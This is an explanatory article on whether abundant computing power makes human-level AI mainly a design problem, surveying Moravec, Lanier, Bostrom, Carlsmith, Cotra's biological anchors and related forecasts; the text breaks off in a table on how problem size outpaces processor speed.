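# Whether abundant computation makes human-level machine intelligence mainly a design problem

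## The claim, and what each side means by it

Human-level machine intelligence means a system that performs about as well as a capable person across most intellectual tasks, although writers differ on exactly how capable it must be. Such a system needs hardware with enough computing power and a design, meaning the architecture, learning rules and programs that make the hardware behave intelligently. For decades, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had neither, but the computing power that a fixed sum of money could buy doubled every one to two years, a trend known as Moore's law. By the late 1990s, several writers were projecting when this computing power would exceed that of a human brain. They disagreed about whether the remaining work would then be mainly a design problem, and about whether cheap hardware would make that problem easier.

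The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier took opposite sides. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have sufficient hardware in the 2020s, with intelligent programs soon after. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but he still expected software to disappoint. Neither man doubted that the machines would come, so the question is what would still be missing if a computer as fast as a brain cost as little as a home computer.

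### Turing's remark

The British mathematician Alan Turing had given an answer half a century earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed the imitation game. In this game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that the problem of building a machine that plays the game well "is mainly one of programming". He thought engineering would have to advance too, but that it would probably advance enough. More speed was probably unnecessary, since the parts of existing machines that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

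Turing then estimated the labour. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to roughly a billion digits. He wanted a quicker method and suggested a program that simulates a child's mind, which teachers would then educate. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that programmers could easily write something like it. He expected this to take more than one attempt, with an experimenter building one child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another.

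Turing called the problem one of programming because he thought the machines of 1950 were already nearly good enough. The 1990s writers thought their machines were far too weak, but they called it a programming problem because they expected hardware to become powerful enough over time.

### The hardware argument

The inference from cheap brain-scale computing power to human-level AI within a few decades is the hardware argument. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found versions of it in Moravec, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. In outline:

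1. Hardware will go on improving exponentially, and within several decades it will offer more processing power than a human brain at low cost.
2. If processing power on that scale were cheap, researchers would probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI within two decades.
3. Therefore human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, described a talk on the same paper and gave slightly different numbers, with cheap human-level processors by about 2040 and human-level AI within thirty years of that. He added the premise that human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Both versions imply that the hardware arrives by about 2040, but they differ on the lag between the hardware and human-level AI, which is the weakest part of the argument.

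Sandberg found the hardware premise "pretty plausible". He reported that critics usually attack premise 2, and named Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers among them. They object that a very fast machine comes with no instructions for running a mind on it.

Premise 2 combines two separable claims: that people can find the software at all, and that cheap hardware will lead them to it within a few decades. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, accepted the first but not the second. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck and nobody had come close to the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to dates. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. Shulman and Sandberg used the argument to ask how the arrival of AI would differ if its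 timing depended on software rather than hardware, instead of simply endorsing it.

### What "processing power" covers

Premise 1 treats processing power as a single quantity, which hides several distinctions.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. It is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. A machine that performs a trillion FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a day, and a machine one tenth as fast does the same amount in ten days.

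Writers in the 1990s more often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction may do arithmetic or only move data, so no fixed rate converts MIPS into FLOP per second. The economist Robin Hanson and several other readers questioned Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson 1998). One of them, Sandberg, objected that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the type of processor, though he granted that this matters less when the estimates are good only to the nearest power of ten. Moravec replied that his test suites usually agreed to within a factor of two.

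Training sets a system's internal values from examples or experience, and running is the use of the system afterwards. A comparison with the speed of a brain covers only the computation for running, and leaves out what researchers use to find a design and teach it, which may be much larger. Turing assumed that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a child. If so, a machine that only matches the brain might need a whole childhood to test one design. A machine a thousand times faster could get through twenty years of experience in about a week, provided that its teachers and surroundings kept up. Hardware well beyond brain scale could therefore make design easier in a way that brain-scale hardware would not.

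The design includes an architecture, which is the arrangement of a system's components and the connections between them, and algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures such as the rule by which a network changes its connections when it learns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same division in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He guessed that the brain uses only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that science was not far from knowing them. He called the initial structure of the network "a more serious problem", one that might require a good deal of coding by hand. The amount would depend on how much of the brain's organisation is inborn. He thought most of that organisation develops through experience, which would keep the design problem small.

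Machines can also reach the same rating in FLOP per second in different ways. A serial machine does one operation at a time, while parallel hardware does many at once. Parallel hardware approaches its rating only when programmers can split the work into pieces that seldom have to wait for each other. Bostrom expected brain-like computation to split well, so that many moderately fast processors would be enough. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), however, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw no advantage in parallelism except speed and found parallel machines "somewhat awkward to program".

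### Three positions under one slogan

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks hardware alone is enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the most confident forecasters, called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical", in a passage from his 2005 book quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Chalmers could have agreed with that statement, but Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030 and Chalmers did not, so agreeing on it settles little of the dispute.

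Some writers, including Chalmers, hold that hardware is necessary and that a hard design problem remains once it is available. Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, argued this in the exchange with Moravec. He wrote that speed is "just one necessary condition", and that the other is the proper structure of intelligent machines. He doubted that speed and memory would be enough to solve several problems: how to represent time, space and complex knowledge, how to assemble the facts behind common sense, and what part a body plays. He also recalled the "fifth generation" project, which produced little, though its planners had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform.

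Moravec held that plentiful hardware makes the design problem easier, so researchers will solve it soon after the hardware arrives. In his replies he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but he allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given an enormous machine. He was confident because evolution had produced intelligence through a finite number of trial-and-error experiments, and he thought engineers could do the same. Kurzweil's predicted date puts him close to Moravec, despite what he wrote about software.

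McCarthy thought the real difficulty was using hardware effectively, and that more of it would barely help. In 2007 he said he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that this was already the orthodox view in the early 1970s, when McCarthy was his adviser and used to joke that the field was short of two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was working on computer vision at the time, and had found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow for even a simple version of the task.

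McCarthy argued that if a program needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that the task requires. His example was chess, where programs played at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He held that better understanding would allow the same play with far less computation. His argument gives a reason to think that a good design could run on a modest machine, but it does not show that people can find that design without using a much bigger machine along the way.

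All three camps can therefore say that human-level AI is a design problem. Duch and Chalmers would mean that a hard problem remains once the hardware is ready, and that it will take an unknown amount of time to solve. Moravec would mean that design is the last step, and that it gets easier with each generation of machines. McCarthy would mean that it had always been a design problem. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on Moravec's paper, expressed this ambiguity in 1998. He guessed that reprogrammable chips had already made the necessary hardware affordable, which left human-level AI as "merely" a small matter of programming. He put the quotation marks around "merely" himself, and programmers have long used "a small matter of programming" as a joke about large tasks.

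### Whether one can replace the other

The two sides disagree about how far hardware and design can substitute for each other. Hanson challenged Moravec on this point: if computing power sets the pace of progress, why not dismiss most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest?

Moravec answered with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each has a computer that costs the same and starts at 100 MIPS. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year, so each researcher's computer reaches the target in year 20. Dismissing half the staff and doubling the others' machines moves the date to year 19. Keeping only ten people, each with a $10 million supercomputer, moves it to year 14, but only if those ten make every discovery the thousand would have made. Moravec did not believe they could, because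 discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so even in his account hardware can replace researchers only up to a point.

Hanson wanted the missing production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. He pointed out that if adding workers never reduced what each one achieved, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, and then hire millions of people.

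Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies a standard function of this kind to AI research:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is research labour, K is hardware, α is the weight on labour, and ρ expresses how easily one input can replace the other. With α = 0.5, K = 1 and ρ = −0.2, output approaches a ceiling of 0.5⁻⁵, or 32, as labour grows without limit, because L^ρ shrinks to zero. Since the weights are equal, unlimited hardware with labour fixed at 1 would give the same ceiling. Duch's "necessary condition" corresponds to this case, in which a shortage of either input limits output. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling, and enough of either input makes up for a shortage of the other.

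Substitution can also take place inside a finished system, where a better program reaches the same result with less computation. That was McCarthy's point about chess, and it is independent of whether faster machines help people to write better programs. The usual way to express it is effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the physical compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, measured against a reference method for which A equals 1. If a developer uses 10 times the compute and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, effective compute rises 30-fold, because the older method would have needed 30 times the original compute to match the result. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the recent growth of effective compute for AI training at about tenfold a year, counting gains in both physical compute and algorithms.

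Multiplying A by C assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on every machine and for every task. If a method helps only on large machines, A depends on C and the two cannot be cleanly separated. If the reference method cannot do a task on a machine of any size, no value of A describes the improvement. The formula also treats doubling A as making up for any halving of C, so anyone who uses it has already assumed that design can substitute for hardware. It has no term for Moravec's claim that A rises because C does.

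## How much computation would match a brain

Before predicting when brain-scale hardware will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how fast a computer must run to do what a brain does. Moravec made his estimate by scaling up from a small piece of nerve tissue whose function he thought he understood. Bostrom also counted the signals that pass between nerve cells, and got an estimate a thousand times higher.

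### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and about a million nerve fibres carry its signals to the brain. Moravec took each signal to be the detection of an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and estimated that the retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. His calculation then runs:

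1. A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions per image.
2. Ten images per second take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The estimate depends heavily on step 3, where Moravec scaled by volume. By his own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons (nerve cells) and the brain about 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count would have given 1 million MIPS, which the largest supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded.

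Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. If Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, the near-even match would fit the estimate. Moravec found that fraction plausible but had no separate measurement of it. If the fraction were one three-thousandth, the same match would imply a brain about a hundred times more powerful than he estimated. Deep Blue may also have used far more computation than good chess requires, as McCarthy argued of chess programs in general.

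Moravec's figure works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He admitted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined behaviour of groups of about a thousand neurons. His hardware requirement therefore assumes that programmers will know what each group does and how to reproduce it with little computation.

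### Counting synapses

Bostrom's higher estimate does not depend on that knowledge. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, and he multiplied:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

The exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to a power of ten.

The estimates range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ depending on how much of this activity a program has to reproduce. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together because the signal would otherwise be lost in the noise. A count of synapses includes all these repeated signals, but a program that reproduces the pool's overall output can leave most of them out. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the retina is more redundant than the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so he took 10¹⁴ as a rough lower bound and 10¹⁷ as a rough upper bound.

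He also pointed out that researchers can replace a thousand neurons with a short program only if they know what those neurons do. If they have to build a whole artificial brain to find out, they can't use this shortcut in the first human-level machine, which would need something closer to 10¹⁷ operations per second. More detailed simulation would require even more computation. Based on the Blue Brain project, which set out to model the chemistry and electrical behaviour of individual neurons, Bostrom estimated in 2005 that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

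### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith returned to the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast advanced AI. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of making the estimate. He sought a speed that would be enough, which may be far above the minimum. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) compared this to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need fewer.

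He gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which models the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He started with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumed that each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second, whereas Bostrom had assumed 100. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arriving at synapses per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought the computation needed for learning would probably fall within the same range, and that slower chemical signals would add little.

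The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith found that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different lighting. He also found that the brain could be anywhere from 10³ to 10⁶ times the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. With Moravec's figure for the retina, these ratios give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, and scaling up from them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Estimates based on the retina therefore span eight powers of ten, partly because they start from different programs. This is one reason Carlsmith gave them less weight.

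The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each FLOP needed to match the brain corresponds to at least one erasure in the brain, a computer needs at most that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive. His communication method, which he discussed only briefly, uses the rate at which the brain moves information as evidence of how much it computes.

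Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. He warned that neuroscientists had reached no consensus. If computer speed doubles every 12 to 18 months, even the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ leaves the date when hardware would match the brain uncertain by 13 to 20 years.

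### When machines reached these speeds

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and assumed the same doubling times. He predicted that the best supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts held. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. According to Carlsmith, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second by 2020 and cost about $1 billion.

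Moravec also expected the leading supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

That forecast was at least close. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100, an accelerator chip that does many arithmetic operations at once, performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost about $10,000 in 2020. The price of computation was then halving roughly every two and a half years, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. If that continued, $1,000 would buy the same speed in about 2028. But a chip is only part of a computer, and the V100's speed was a thousandth of Bostrom's upper figure.

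These comparisons are also less exact than they look, because the estimates count different things. Moravec counted computer instructions, Bostrom counted bits crossing synapses, and Carlsmith counted FLOP. Imitating one signal at a synapse might take one FLOP or a hundred, depending on the model. A chip's rating is also a maximum, reached only when data arrive as fast as the chip can process them.

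Memory can limit a brain simulation before speed does. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He did not have that much, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would be adequate, and warned readers that they could not tell from his figures alone which actual computers would match a person.

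### Running a mind and training one

All of these figures are speeds for running a finished system. Training one takes far more computation, because it means running the system over and over. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that recognises what is in a picture. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. Discovering a design takes even more computation, because researchers train many systems that fail.

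Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into every machine. If the robot's computer matched his estimate for the brain, the training computer would run 10¹⁷ instructions per second.

Another rough guide is the total computation a brain does over many years. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. At full speed, Fugaku could do that much arithmetic in about a month. Blue Gene/L, which had passed Moravec's figure in 2005, would have needed about 120 years.

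### Biological anchors

To forecast transformative AI (TAI), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train with the methods of 2020 and when a developer could afford it. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, defines TAI as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as human-level intelligence.

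She based her answers on six biological anchors, each a different guess about which biological quantity is the right guide. Epoch AI summarised them in 2022:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network that needs 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
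| Genome | A brain-speed system with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with 10³ to 10⁶ seconds per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

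Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The "horizon" is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. It is very short for predicting the next word but may be years for running a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

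The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher than the 10²⁴ FLOP from the simple multiplication above, partly because engineers' designs are usually worse than nature's. A low figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, already had a substantial chance of using enough compute for transformative AI.

Cotra then projected falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets, and estimated a 10% chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Her forecast therefore depends on her estimate of how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required, as well as on hardware trends.

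### The objection that a different design needs different resources

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky argued that they will use computation just as differently, and that people take comparing their computation seriously only because they know so little about how either would use it.

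In his account, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no good graph of knowledge and do not know how fast the computing power needed falls as knowledge grows. He thought a person who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses, while someone who understood little might need far more.

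He had a technical reason to expect savings in computation. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to work on a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence in that time. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parts working in parallel, but those parts cannot in general imitate its long chain of steps. Some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation may therefore take a chip little.

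Yudkowsky imagines Moravec answering that if evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence with this much computation, engineers with the same amount should be able to work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky replies that supercomputers should then already be better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Another possible answer to the comparison with watts is that extra computation has often improved AI systems, while extra power helps mainly by running more computation.

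A stronger defence of Cotra's method is that it does not need to predict which design will succeed. As Epoch AI pointed out, training one enormous model is an unusually wasteful route to AI, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a soft upper bound on when AI arrives. A design that needed less computation would only bring that date forward. This argument holds only if the wasteful route would succeed at all, and Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. The bound also rules out very little, because 10⁴¹ FLOP is so far out of reach.

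Later evidence favours parts of both positions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the forecast with later events. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computation were fairly close. She had also assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was about 200%. Largely because of this difference, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that she and a later version of her model had assumed. With the newer figures, that version put human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

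Alexander saw no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected, and he thought progress had been smooth enough for Cotra's way of measuring it. But Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about how fast knowledge reduces the need for hardware, a rate Yudkowsky had said nobody knew how to plot.

### What a hardware date can tell

Bostrom's forecasts were also more accurate about hardware than about neuroscience. His dates for supercomputers were right, but he had guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. In 2020 Carlsmith still found that researchers could not reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI when Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

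Passing a training threshold did not show when transformative AI would arrive, either. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its language model PaLM, according to Epoch AI, more than the 10²⁴ FLOP given by the simple lifetime calculation. Epoch AI wrote in May 2022, after PaLM's release, that nobody had yet developed transformative AI. Reaching the brain's total helps only if the learning method gets as much out of each operation as a child's brain does.

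None of this refutes Moravec's hardware argument, which linked the arrival of intelligent programs to cheap machines. Computers costing $1,000 reached his estimate of the brain's computation only in the 2020s. Shulman and Sandberg's version of the argument allows two decades from that point for finding the software, so most of that time remains. If matching a brain takes closer to 10¹⁷ operations per second, the two decades have not started yet.

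## Whether programs improve as machines get faster

Moravec thought the history of AI supported the second premise of the hardware argument, that cheap computing power will lead researchers to the right programs. That history seems at first to count against the premise, because computers improved enormously between the 1950s and the 1990s while AI programs improved far less.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

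Moravec attributed the slow progress to the machines that AI researchers used. He estimated that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

In the late 1950s, the few centres for AI research had the largest computers of the day. Then the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed the people who had paid for them. Military funding fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and in the 1980s a modest budget had to cover many more research groups. As hardware improved, laboratories bought cheaper machines of about the same speed:

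| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By these prices, the cost of 1 MIPS fell by a factor of a few thousand, well short of 100,000. Even so, the few million dollars that a laboratory once spent on one computer would have bought a few thousand MIPS at the 1990 price. In *The big freeze*, a chart from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) rated 1 MIPS below the power of an insect.

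By 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper machines, so they began to buy faster ones. The power available to one program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. A later version of the chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, shows 1,000 MIPS in 2000, which matches yearly doubling from 1 MIPS in 1990.

Programs improved quickly as machines got faster. Mobile robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across country by the late 1990s. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and the same run at 1 MIPS would have taken almost five years.

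Moravec compared the early researchers' position to that of a mouse, whose brain is about a thousandth the size of a person's. He doubted that a mouse could achieve human intelligence. He estimated that a human brain was 100 million times as powerful as a 1-MIPS computer.

### From hand-written programs to learned ones

Moravec also thought that faster machines changed the kind of program that worked best. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were short and carefully written by hand, because the machines were too slow to run unnecessary instructions. At 100 MIPS, a program could test many hypotheses against an image. This required more adjustable values than a programmer could set well, so researchers had the program learn them from examples.

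Character recognition programs improved as computers got faster. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. Programmers had built their detectors for the parts of letters by hand, and the programs learned very little. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and the best programs of 1998 learned everything from examples.

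Speech recognition was similar. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which understood several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of specialised circuitry. Its word detectors were tables of probabilities that an automatic procedure had worked out from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

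This trend leaves people less to design, because they write the learning procedure and collect the examples, and the computer works out the details. Moravec's claim about this trend has held up better than his other claims about software. Programs that recognise speech, handwriting and images now learn almost everything from examples.

However, machine learning was possible at speeds far below 100 MIPS. Moravec himself mentioned Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1958, which ran on an IBM 704 at less than 1 MIPS. The program learned how to score positions, and it beat a state champion, although draughts is a much simpler problem than understanding speech.

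### Cause or timing

Programs improved in the 1990s as machines got faster, but computers also had more memory, researchers had more recordings and images to learn from, and there were more computer scientists. Moravec therefore needed evidence that speed itself made a difference.

Some of his examples show directly that speed can make a known program useful, which is a smaller claim than that speed helps people discover new programs. Robot vision programs could already find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS, the same programs would finish in under four seconds, and a robot could start using them without anyone having to invent anything.

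Chess comes closer to a controlled comparison. While most AI researchers worked at 1 MIPS, companies such as IBM, Control Data and Cray lent chess programmers some of the fastest machines available. Chess programs improved steadily through the decades when robotics stood still. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, a store of recorded openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. But the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers, so hardware was not its only advantage over robotics.

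In 2004 Moravec recalled that he first wrote up his view in 1974, when he estimated that matching the brain would take about a million times the power of the computers in AI laboratories. His colleagues thought this far too pessimistic. If they had been right, robots should have improved without much faster machines, but they improved when the machines did. Because Moravec had stated his view beforehand, this timing supports it more strongly than if he had invented the explanation afterwards.

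Hanson doubted that Moravec's examples, which came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, were representative. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress there depended on processor speed. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program had, and they blamed slow progress on the amount that someone would have to enter. Faster processors might not help with those problems.

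Moravec replied that these researchers had copied only the conscious surface of human thought. He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether people could collect that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec did not claim that they could. He said that larger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for this work.

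Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, eventually absorbed much of that knowledge from what people had written, a lot of it on the internet. Training them took enormous amounts of computation, so the problems that Hanson's researchers had thought were limited by knowledge turned out to depend on hardware too. Hardware alone was not enough, because the text had to exist first and researchers had to find a network design that could learn from it.

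Hanson also asked whose computer speed was supposed to determine the rate of AI progress. If it was that of the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that nobody in the field had a fast machine before 1990. Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money to buy and maintain a supercomputer, and that almost all supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. A few laboratories did have a large parallel computer called the Connection Machine, but they found it hard to program and seldom used it. He added that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that more computing power was unnecessary. His history therefore shows that few people tested the effect of fast hardware on AI before 1990, but not that fast hardware would have improved their programs.

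Moravec later conceded more to McCarthy, allowing in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that a sufficiently abstract program could produce humanlike intelligence on existing computers. A program that imitates the brain in larger pieces needs less computation, but there are more ways to write it, and the efficient ones are harder to find. He thought that finding the most efficient programs might be "superhumanly difficult". On this view, extra hardware lets researchers succeed with less efficient programs, which are easier to find.

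### Software that gets worse

Lanier looked at everyday software and saw the opposite trend from Moravec. He argued that as processors became faster and memory cheaper, programs became slower and more bloated until they had used up the improvement. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and engineers had learned to run larger databases and networks. In speech recognition and translation, programs had begun to learn from examples, as Moravec had described.

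Lanier blamed much of the trouble on brittleness. A single wrong instruction can stop a whole program, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt usually stays up. Brittleness also makes old code hard to replace, because other programs rely on exactly how it behaves. Programmers therefore build on top of it, and as a system grows they spend more time on small incompatibilities between parts that different people wrote for different purposes. Moore's law makes this worse by pushing companies to release new versions quickly, because programmers on a deadline have little reason to make the next programmer's work easier.

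In *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, Lanier (2001) gave the computer file as an example. Until the early 1980s, some designers wanted to keep everything in one large database instead of files, and the first, unreleased version of the Macintosh had no files. But the operating system Unix had them, and soon every other system did too. Replacing them would now mean changing almost every program in the world. Lanier expected files to last at least another fifty years, and halfway through that period they show no sign of disappearing.

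In the same piece he narrowed his claim. He thought that Moore's law fails for anything with a complicated connection to its surroundings, whether or not it is software. A memory chip has a simple job and can be copied a billion times. A program that predicts the result of surgery has to fit real bodies, and the first one took 18 years and 5,000 patients before anyone could test whether it was usable. A faster processor would have shortened very little of that work.

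### Problems that grow faster than processors

Lanier's other argument, a mathematical one, was that making a problem twice as large usually makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. Around 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files so that he could search them by content. Ten years later he had a much faster laptop, but the indexing had to run overnight.

Suppose that the time T grows with the square of the amount of data n, and falls in proportion to the speed of the machine s:

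T = k × n² ÷ s

If a program's work grows with the square of its data, ten times as much data means 100 times as much work. A machine ten times as fast would then take ten times as long to finish, so a one-hour job would take ten hours.

The effect depends on how steeply the work grows. For Lanier's imagined computer, a million times faster than his own, the gain in the same running time would be:

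| How the work grows | What the faster machine can handle |
|---|---|
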